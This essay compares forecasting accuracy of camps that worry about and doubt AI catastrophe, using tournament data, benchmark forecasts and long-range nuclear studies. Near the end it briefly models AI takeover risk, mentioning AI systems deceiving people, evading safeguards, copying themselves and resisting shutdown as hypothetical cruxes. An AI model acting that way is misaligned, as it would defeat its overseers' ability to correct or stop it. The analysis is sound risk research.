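Miller found the same problem in tests for language models. One reading test asks many questions about each passage. When he allowed for this, the margin of error on a model's average score tripled, so each question provided about a ninth as much information as an independent one.

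The remedy is to ask about events with different causes. Liptay and colleagues used questions from a set that Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had generated automatically, with diversity as one of their aims. The questions covered court cases, extreme weather, rocket launches and Iran's nuclear programme. A tournament on AI could similarly add questions about chip exports, lawsuits or hiring to its questions about test scores, and spread them over several years. But the further the questions move from AI progress, the less obvious it is that they measure the relevant skill.

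### Which traits go with accuracy?

Because forecasting records on AI are short, it helps to look for other signs of a good forecaster. Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed the research on such signs and ran their own comparison on 515 Good Judgment Project participants who had worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves. When they could measure a trait from a person's forecasts, they measured it on one half and compared it with accuracy on the other.

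| Trait | Correlation with accuracy | Chance that the better scorer is more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 | 77% |
| Agreement with the crowd's forecast | 0.60 | 70% |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 | 65% |
| Changing forecasts often | 0.32 | 60% |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 | 59% |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 | 53% |
| Open-mindedness questionnaire | 0.10 | 53% |

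The last column applies the formula given earlier. An advanced degree had a correlation of only 0.01.

The participants forecast political and economic events that mostly resolved within months, so the table doesn't directly show how valid any marker is for AI risk. If a trait is linked to judgement about AI risk only through this general forecasting skill, the correlation between trait and judgement is the product of their separate correlations with the skill. If the skill had a correlation of 0.5 with judgement about AI risk, the 0.27 for reasoning tests would shrink to about 0.14, and the likelihood ratio to about 1.2.

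*Past accuracy* is clearly the best predictor. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 participants through 199 questions. They picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had answered about 15 on average. The best group stayed ahead for the remaining two years. This is consistent with the sample-size calculation, because Mellers and colleagues compared the two ends of a large field and averaged over 100 people at each end. Even past accuracy becomes less reliable with time. Atanasov and Himmelstein put its correlation from one yearly season to the next at about 0.45, compared with 0.74 for questions from the same period.

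Studies differ on how well *reasoning tests* predict forecasting accuracy. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, gave 1,194 people a long battery of tests, on tasks such as number patterns and reasoning about probabilities, and found a correlation of 0.67 with accuracy, much higher than the 0.27 in the table. The longer battery probably explains part of the gap, but so does the choice of participants. Those in the Good Judgment Project all had degrees and scored well above average on reasoning tests. Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that IQ would predict little in a tournament that admitted only people with an IQ above 140, because their scores would be so close together.

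The same problem arises with the AI camps, since most prominent people in both are plainly clever. If their test scores were spread only half as widely as those of Merkle's participants, the standard correction for a restricted range would reduce the correlation of 0.67 to about 0.41. Merkle and colleagues also found that the tests were more informative about weak forecasters than about strong ones. The paper *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that includes some real forecasting questions and accounts for 75% of the variation in accuracy, but a third of known superforecasters did not score in its top quarter.

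Mellers and colleagues found that frequent updating correlated with accuracy at 0.49, more strongly than any other trait they measured. But people who revise a forecast in its last week have more news to go on than people who don't. When they counted only each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared. Someone who revises her estimate of AI risk every month may be conscientious, but she won't gain the same advantage, because no outcome is approaching.

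*Agreement with the crowd* is attractive because researchers can measure it before any question resolves. Its correlation with accuracy is still 0.52 when they use only first forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein expected measures of this kind to be the most useful ones in a tournament on existential risk, where some questions would take up to a century to resolve. They also note that such measures may overlook accurate forecasters with unusual views. In the AI dispute, somebody also has to choose the crowd. On the risk of extinction itself, a crowd of superforecasters would favour the sceptics and a crowd of AI safety researchers would favour the concerned, so the marker wouldn't be independent. It would be fairer to measure agreement on questions the camps don't dispute.

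*Styles of thinking* are a less reliable marker than their popularity suggests. In a 2005 study of political experts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, had more realistic confidence in their forecasts than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. But Atanasov and Himmelstein found no significant relationship between these styles and accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. Having one big idea is therefore not enough reason to discount a leading figure in either camp.

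The way people explain their forecasts may be more useful. In two studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, forecasters who more often cited comparable past cases were more accurate (correlations of 0.18 and 0.32), and those who wrote more about the future were less accurate. But counting references to the past might not separate the camps at all, because both make them. The sceptics argue from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned participants in the 2023 study cited the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived.

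Past cases can also mislead. Liptay and colleagues asked expert human forecasters to examine 130 questions on which the team's best single agent had done badly, and the experts found serious reasoning errors on 24. One recurring error was to extrapolate too strictly from past frequencies after something had disrupted the process behind them. People concerned about AI risk accuse sceptics of this mistake, and sceptics reply that nothing has yet disrupted the process.

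## Which camp has forecast deep learning progress more accurately?

Over all the XPT questions with known answers, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, though the experts were more worried about AI. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk. On AI tests, the experts underestimated progress by less than the superforecasters did. AI has also improved faster since 2022 than most forecasters expected, which seems to favour the concerned camp.

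### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. The organisers then put them into teams, which discussed the forecasts and wrote up the best case for the team's median and the case for higher and lower figures. There were 172 questions, many of them optional. On numerical questions, such as how cheap computing power would become, people gave five figures, ranging from one they were 95% sure the result would exceed to one they thought it had only a 5% chance of exceeding. So we can also work out how probable they thought the eventual result was.

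The institute's posts give conflicting counts of the people in each group. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Her count must be right, because she also reports that 89 superforecasters completed the survey before the tournament.

The institute found its experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. Williams warns that the experts on biological risk were probably more worried than their field as a whole, and the same is likely true of the AI experts, because the institute recruited them in the same way. Comparing experts with superforecasters is therefore a rough substitute for comparing the two camps.

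### The AI questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* picks out four results on AI. Three are scores on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test questions for AI systems. MATH has competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. The fourth result is that AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

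| Result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was. Some of the experts' forecasts aren't bad on their own, since a result with a 25% chance should happen one time in four. But all four results were surprises in the same direction, which is more worrying. The superforecasters were further off on every one, and gave the Olympiad result about a one in forty chance.

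### One surprise or four?

The last column of the table gives a likelihood ratio for each result. It compares two pictures of AI progress, the experts' and the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent pieces of evidence, we could multiply the ratios:

2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65.

An onlooker who had thought the two pictures equally plausible would then be more than 98% sure that the experts' was the better one.

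But questions about AI are rarely independent. If these four were, the superforecasters' answers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four things would happen, and hardly any of the superforecasters can have believed the chance was that low.

If all four results instead reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, we should count it only once. The geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for these results was 21%, and the superforecasters' was 7.5%. The ratio is about 2.8, so an onlooker who started at even odds should now be 74% confident in the experts' picture.

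The right figure is probably a little higher. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a sharp acceleration to April 2024, around the time companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The Olympiad gold of 2025 may therefore be partly a separate surprise. Two independent surprises of the same size would give a ratio of about 8, still far below 65.

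Even a ratio of 8 would only be evidence about who had the better picture of AI progress. The institute also chose these four results because they were striking, and the 38 questions included other indicators of AI progress.

### Did earlier contests find the same thing?

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran forecasting contests on AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the results. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. The superforecasters, who worked through the forecasting company Hypermind, made the largest errors. Steinhardt himself and the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, made the best-calibrated forecasts. By the second year, the machine learning researchers had corrected much of their error, but the superforecasters' predictions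 were still too low.

This makes it less likely that the XPT's superforecasters were an unlucky sample. But the contests overlapped with the XPT in time and both asked about MATH, so their results partly reflect the same surprise. The Metaculus users' success also counts against the view that only specialists can forecast AI.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a 2016 survey in which AI researchers estimated when machines would reach a list of milestones. The paper acknowledges that political experts had done worse than crude extrapolation in a long-running study, but argues that AI might be easier to forecast because progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been remarkably regular. Respondents expected many of the milestones within ten years, so the results would eventually show which individuals were reliable. Those ten years have now passed,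 but comparing the camps would require matching each respondent's dates with their view of the risk, which can't be done with medians for the whole field.

### Accuracy over all 38 questions

The experts' lead on AI questions in the XPT disappears when we include the questions on energy, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. With groups of 80 and 89 people, a test can reliably detect a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations, so it could have missed a modest lead for either group, but not a large one. For comparison, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

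The climate questions help to explain the result. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were more so:

- Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.
- Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

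Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. A sceptic could say that people who choose to work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, and that the AI experts happened to choose one that advanced quickly. The superforecasters' mistakes are harder to explain by a single bias. They can't just have assumed that technology changes slowly, because they overestimated progress on hydrogen too.

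Two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as individual participants. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend.

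Whether extrapolation favours the sceptics, who tend to expect gradual change, depends on which trend one extends. An economist who extends two centuries of growth statistics will expect a fairly ordinary future, while someone who extends the last five years of AI test scores will expect machines to outperform people on most tests quite soon. Extrapolation can also underestimate progress. The best score on Epoch AI's combined index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, so a straight-line forecast made in early 2024 would soon have been too low.

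### Were the more accurate participants more worried?

The organisers sorted participants into four equal groups by accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is the most direct evidence we have on whether good short-range forecasters belong to one camp, and it doesn't favour either camp.

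A weak relationship is still possible. With 169 people, chance will often move a correlation by up to 0.15 in either direction. Scores on 38 questions are also noisy, especially if people skip some, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. If noise accounted for half of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, which could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

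The score also mixes AI with other subjects. A forecaster might be excellent on AI and poor on hydrogen, and only the AI record would matter much to someone judging the dispute from outside. It would be more relevant to correlate estimates of AI risk with accuracy on the AI questions alone, though the result would rest on even fewer questions and mostly reflect the same one or two surprises.

There is another reason to expect a correlation near zero. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. People who give similar answers to the same questions will get similar scores, even if one is a better judge. A tournament can show which camp forecasts better only if it includes near-term questions on which they disagree,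 and the XPT had few.

### How did a mostly worried group do in 2025?

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest began inviting people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, analysed the results with the survey's organisers. Most participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Three-quarters of participants gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030. So the sample came largely from the concerned camp, and from its more junior members, since 73% had some experience in AI but most of those had five years or less.

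| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
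| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Only the Cybench forecast was far off, and the group overestimated SWE-bench Verified. Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer on the five benchmarks, so participants' confidence was about right there, but only 58% did on revenue.

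Some of the accuracy was luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the top score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards, and combining the forecasts from both periods produced the near-perfect 40%.

The group did worse on questions about AI's effects. Its revenue forecast was barely half the true figure, even though few people anywhere expected faster progress than the group did, and its forecast of public concern was three times too high. Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from its models, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so these median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly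 worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% each time would have scored.

Comparing these benchmark forecasts with the XPT's doesn't show that worried people forecast AI better. The AI Digest group was forecasting one year ahead, while the XPT's participants were forecasting up to three. By the end of 2024 everyone also knew that AI had exceeded the forecasts of 2022, and a sceptic could have adjusted for that as easily as anyone else.

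In Epoch AI's one comparison within the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the five benchmarks, and people who expected them later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The *p*-value was 0.39, which means two equally accurate groups would differ by at least this much 39% of the time. The later group led by about 0.09 standard deviations, and the data are compatible with anything from a lead of 0.3 to a deficit of 0.1.

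This is good evidence that expecting human-level AI soon did not make people much better or worse at forecasting benchmarks. Those who expected it sooner tended to forecast higher scores, so the two groups were not just giving the same answers.

But the survey compares people by their timelines, and most people in both groups were worried about AI. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2045 and thinks it will probably kill everyone belongs to the concerned camp, but the survey would have put her in the later-timeline group. To compare the camps, we would need scores from people who put the risk below 1% or so, and a sample recruited mainly through AI Digest's own channels is unlikely to include many of them.

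### What has the expert panel got right so far?

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a larger and more regular survey, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP. The institute puts monthly questions to more than 330 AI experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from industry and policy, as well as 60 superforecasters and members of the general public. Like the XPT, LEAP compares these groups rather than the two camps. Most of its questions are still open, but a few already have informative results.

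One concerned the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in that section by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of that forecast.

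That error is smaller than it sounds because, as a reader of the post pointed out, the section contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a forecast of 14% amounts to about two, so the experts were too low by about three problems. When the panel answered, the best systems had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. The superforecasters disagreed widely, and a quarter of them expected at least 60% by 2030. The institute plans to identify the most accurate forecasters on questions like this and examine their other beliefs, which would be a much better test of the camps than comparing group medians.

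Another question used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems. A system has an "80% time horizon" of three hours if it succeeds four times in five on software tasks that take a human expert three hours. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that METR doesn't measure every model, so the published record may lag behind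 the best systems.

Superforecasters were no more cautious than experts about when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, two years before the median expert. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact on society by about twice as much as experts did. They seem to have learned from their earlier mistakes. Their new forecasts will reveal less about which group is more accurate, because the two groups now largely agree.

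#### The Millennium Prize question

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, and before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. In the summer of 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the experts' median forecasts as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them said at least 50% and another quarter said 10% or less.

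The breakthrough came within about a year. Kai Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) recounts that OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

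Yet the forecast for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no". The panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, and Clay's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he cut his estimate for 2027 to 2% after finding these rules. He will get an excellent score on that item because he read them. For 2030 he said 40%, twice the median, and that question could still resolve either way. Clay took more than seven years to recognise the one earlier solution, and the same delay would mean that a proof from 2026 was not recognised until 2033.

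So the scores on this question will partly measure knowledge of prize rules. They also won't distinguish the panel's experts from its superforecasters, because the experts' median for 2030 was 20.4% and the superforecasters' was 20.5%.

The reasons people gave are more revealing than their numbers. Many who gave high estimates relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might solve one of the problems within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. The solution came from a rival company about twenty months after he spoke. Many who gave low estimates thought current AI couldn't do creative mathematics without an entirely new design. One expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the prize problems.

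The second group was wrong about mathematics. This error counts against sceptics who, like LeCun, think that present methods will stall before they reach human ability. It counts much less against sceptics who always expected very capable machines but doubt that such machines would cause a catastrophe.

### Why do forecasts of slow progress fail first?

Most of the surprises so far have contradicted forecasts of slow progress. We should expect some of this even if the people who made those forecasts are as accurate as everyone else, because their predictions can fail sooner. A prediction that no AI system will pass a certain test before the end of 2030 could fail tomorrow, while a prediction that one will pass by then can't fail until 2031.

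Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast whether AI will reach each of 100 milestones by the end of 2030. Ana gives every milestone a 70% chance and Ben gives every one 30%. In fact, AI will reach 50 of them, 20 by the end of 2026 and another 30 by the end of 2030.

| When we score them | Milestones settled | Ana's Brier score | Ben's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 20 reached | 0.09 | 0.49 |
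| End of 2030 | 50 reached, 50 missed | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Ana and Ben are equally good forecasters, but at the end of 2026 Ana looks far better because all 50 milestones that Ben forecast correctly are still unresolved.

A real example comes from the XPT, where forecasters predicted how much developers would spend on the most expensive AI training run by 2024. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters' answer was already wrong when the institute published its results, so someone must have already spent more. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's much higher forecast for 2025 might have turned out to be even less accurate, but nobody could tell yet.

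The Olympiad question has the same bias. It asked in which year AI would first win gold, so it closed in 2025 only because AI succeeded. The LEAP question on time horizons is similar, since a record can't go down unless METR revises its measurements. After the May result, a forecast of 3.4 hours could be at most 18 minutes too high, but it could be too low by any amount.

The best protection is to score forecasts only on questions that close on a fixed date whatever happens. The XPT's climate questions did, which is one reason they could show that people were too optimistic. An onlooker who can't wait for such questions to close should also count the milestones that AI hasn't reached yet. If Ana said AI would probably pass a test by the end of 2026 and no system has by then, that is evidence for Ben, even if her forecast for 2030 is still open. LEAP makes this easier by asking about several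 dates for each milestone.

The two kinds of outcome also differ in how much evidence they provide. One XPT question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in favour of the experts. If he doesn't, it will be 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09, in favour of the superforecasters. About 26 independent questions with the same forecasts would all have to resolve negatively to offset one that resolved positively.

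## Does accuracy about near-term AI progress carry over to judgement about catastrophe?

If one camp eventually proved clearly better at forecasting AI progress, an onlooker would still have to decide how much this should affect her view of extinction risk. People often confuse the question of whether accurate forecasters tend to hold a particular view of the risk with the question of whether someone's accuracy about the near term makes her view of the risk more likely to be right.

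The XPT's organisers compared participants' accuracy scores with their risk estimates and found almost no correlation. That result is a poor guide to whether accurate forecasters judge the risk better, which we can't test directly because nobody has the correct estimate to compare with. Suppose the evidence best supports an estimate of 2%. Accurate forecasters might all answer between 1% and 4%, while inaccurate ones range from 0.1% to 40%. If both groups centred on 2%, accuracy wouldn't correlate with worry, but the accurate forecasters' estimates would usually be closer to 2%. Researchers could look for this pattern in the XPT's data by checking whether the accurate participants agreed with each other more closely than the inaccurate ones did.

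A strong correlation could also mislead. If accurate forecasters all assumed that next year would resemble this year, they would score well on most short-range questions and also give extinction a low probability. But that assumption would be wrong if AI made the future very different from the past.

Both sides include good forecasters. Nine of the eleven sceptics in the 2023 study were superforecasters, and Rosenberg and colleagues report that several of the concerned participants had strong public records on short-range questions.

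### Which parts of the risk do benchmark forecasts test?

For AI to cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own aims, several things have to go wrong. Someone has to build a capable enough system, the system has to have dangerous goals, its developers' safeguards have to fail, and everyone else has to respond too late or too weakly. We can write the probability as a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(capable AI) × P(dangerous goals, given capable AI) × P(safeguards fail, given both) × P(human response fails, given all three).

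| Part of the judgement | What benchmark forecasts test | Questions that would test it better |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress on well-defined tasks | Can AI run a factory, or do research without help? |
| Goals | Almost nothing | Do AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown? |
| Safeguards | Almost nothing | Do developers catch such behaviour and stop it? |
| Human response | Nothing | Do governments act after a serious incident? |

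The camps' disagreement seems to lie mostly in the last three rows. Both gave medians close to 90% for very capable AI by 2100. Dividing the overall estimates by these figures implies about a 23% chance of catastrophe once such AI exists for the concerned camp, and about 0.13% for the sceptical camp. Dividing medians gives only an approximation, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants about different causes of extinction by 2100. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would cause it intentionally, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%, a ratio of 600. For extinction through people's misuse of AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17. So the camps differ most about what AI systems will try to do, and a record of predicting test scores tells us little about who is right on that question.

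### Does underrating capability distort the whole estimate?

The concerned camp can reply that judging the four parts doesn't take separate skills. A more capable system is better at hiding its goals, evading safeguards and outpacing governments, so someone who underestimates capability will underestimate all four parts. If each is half what it should be, the final estimate will be a sixteenth of the correct figure. If each is too low by a factor of 3.6, a true risk of 20% will be estimated at 0.12%.

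The two sides may also still disagree about capability, because their agreement about 2100 doesn't cover how soon AI will reach that level or how far it will go beyond it. One concerned participant argued that developers would soon move from human-level AI to systems far better than human experts. Some sceptics' estimates depend on timing. A participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James said that his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

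In the XPT, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction by 2100, to about 1%, when they supposed that human-level or economically transformative AI would arrive by 2070. That was still well below the AI experts' unconditional 3%.

Sceptics can answer that human survival depends largely on politics and logistics. Several pointed out that people live in remote places and that an AI would need advanced robots, or a lot of human help, to reach them. Others expected companies to take years to adopt new technology and governments to react long before the danger became extreme. If they are right, experience of forecasting wars, elections and regulation may be more useful than knowing how quickly language models improve. The concerned camp can object that all this experience comes from a world where people were the most capable agents.

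The logistical argument explains only part of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics. That is a 32-fold difference, compared with 167-fold for existential catastrophe, so the camps would still disagree strongly even if they agreed about how hard it is to kill the last survivors.

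Sceptics had accused the concerned camp of misjudging how people would respond to AI, and the camp has already been surprised once on this point. Six of its eleven members lowered their estimates during the study, and three of them cited the reaction of governments and the public in the spring of 2023. One went from 60% to 30%. Another had come to expect regulation in Europe and America and admitted, "I did not really include this as part of my original model".

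These arguments affect how much weight near-term accuracy deserves. Suppose accuracy on benchmarks has a correlation of 0.6 with skill at judging capability, and none with the other component skills. If the component skills are independent and skill at judging capability accounts for a share *k* of the variance in overall skill, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and overall skill is 0.6 × √*k*.

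If the concerned camp is right that capability affects everything, *k* is close to 1 and the correlation is close to 0.6. The more accurate of two forecasters would then be the better judge of the risk about 70% of the time, by the formula given earlier. If the sceptics are right and *k* is only 5%, the correlation falls to 0.13 and the 70% falls to 54%. Both camps can accept the same scores, but they can't easily agree on how much weight to give them, because that depends on where the danger comes from.

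### How accurate are forecasts decades ahead?

The AI dispute is about an event up to 75 years away, and there is very little evidence about forecasting skill over such periods. Open Philanthropy reviewed old long-range forecasts and found that many were too imprecise to score. The information needed to check the precise ones was sometimes missing.

The best systematic evidence comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen people in 1988, and 34 in 1997, estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries and groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. By 2022 every outcome was known. India, Pakistan and North Korea had tested nuclear weapons, and nine of the 40 possible border changes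 and secessions had happened.

| Subject | Brier score of specialists | Brier score of others | Specialists' false alarms | Others' false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 | 23% | 45% |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 24% | 27% |

A false alarm here is an event that a forecaster thought more likely than not but that didn't happen. The percentages are shares of all such forecasts. Specialists on nuclear weapons were clearly more accurate than the others, while specialists on borders weren't. The nuclear specialists also beat a rule that always gave the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

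The specialists' advantage lasted in longer-range forecasts. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by the same team, measures how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a change that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 50%. For nuclear forecasts 25 years ahead, specialists scored 97% and generalists 89%, a wider gap than for shorter-range forecasts. So knowledge that helps people forecast five years ahead can still help them 25 years ahead, at least in the same subject.

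But these questions were about slow changes in a short list of plausible candidates, which Tetlock and colleagues chose to give forecasters a fair chance. Only four participants in 1988 and eleven in 1997 were nuclear specialists. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, calls even these forecasts "medium-term".

#### Forecasting nuclear war

The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. That question is closer to the AI case because it concerns a catastrophe with hardly any precedent.

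| Period from 1997 | Average among proliferation specialists | Average among others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack had occurred by 2022, so the specialists scored better for the first 25 years. But the two groups gave nearly the same answers for the periods whose outcome is still unknown, so trusting the specialists more barely changes an onlooker's estimate for 2097.

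The specialists' figures are also more consistent with each other. If the risk stays constant, an 11% chance over 25 years becomes 1 − (1 − 0.11)⁴, or about 37%, over 100 years, close to the 40% they gave. The others' 18% would become about 55%, but they gave 42%. Their 100-year estimate may have been close to the specialists' only because they started with a high 25-year estimate and then didn't fully add up the risk over time.

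Forecasts of nuclear proliferation were barely correlated with forecasts of nuclear war (between −0.07 and 0.15). Belief that nuclear deterrence is robust had a much stronger correlation, −0.77, with the estimated chance of nuclear war within a century. The AI debate could easily be similar, with forecasts of catastrophe depending little on forecasts of capability and much more on views about AI's goals. However, the study had 34 participants, so it could have missed a modest relationship between forecasts of proliferation and forecasts of war.

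The specialists' better scores on nuclear war are weak evidence of better judgement, because they depend on one event not happening. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists would then have done worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. A forecaster who gives a catastrophe a low probability will score well every year until it happens, whether or not the estimate was sensible.

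### What did the two camps expect to see by 2030?

The 2023 study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Neither group's median moved far from where it began, at 25% for the concerned group and 0.10% for the sceptics. The main task was to find *cruxes*, here meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100.

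Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions that took about ten minutes each to answer, then chose a few for about an hour's work. For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high the risk would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues used these answers to calculate what each person's estimate of the risk should be if it didn't happen.

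| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptical | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a coding milestone | 65% | 70% | 25% | 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% |
| US government requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.10% |
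| AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |

All the figures are medians. The sceptics thought AI more likely to solve new mathematics problems. A mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so the sceptics will probably score better on that question, but the result would barely affect either camp's estimate of the risk. The camps disagreed sharply about compulsory testing, but the median person in each said that the answer wouldn't change their view at all.

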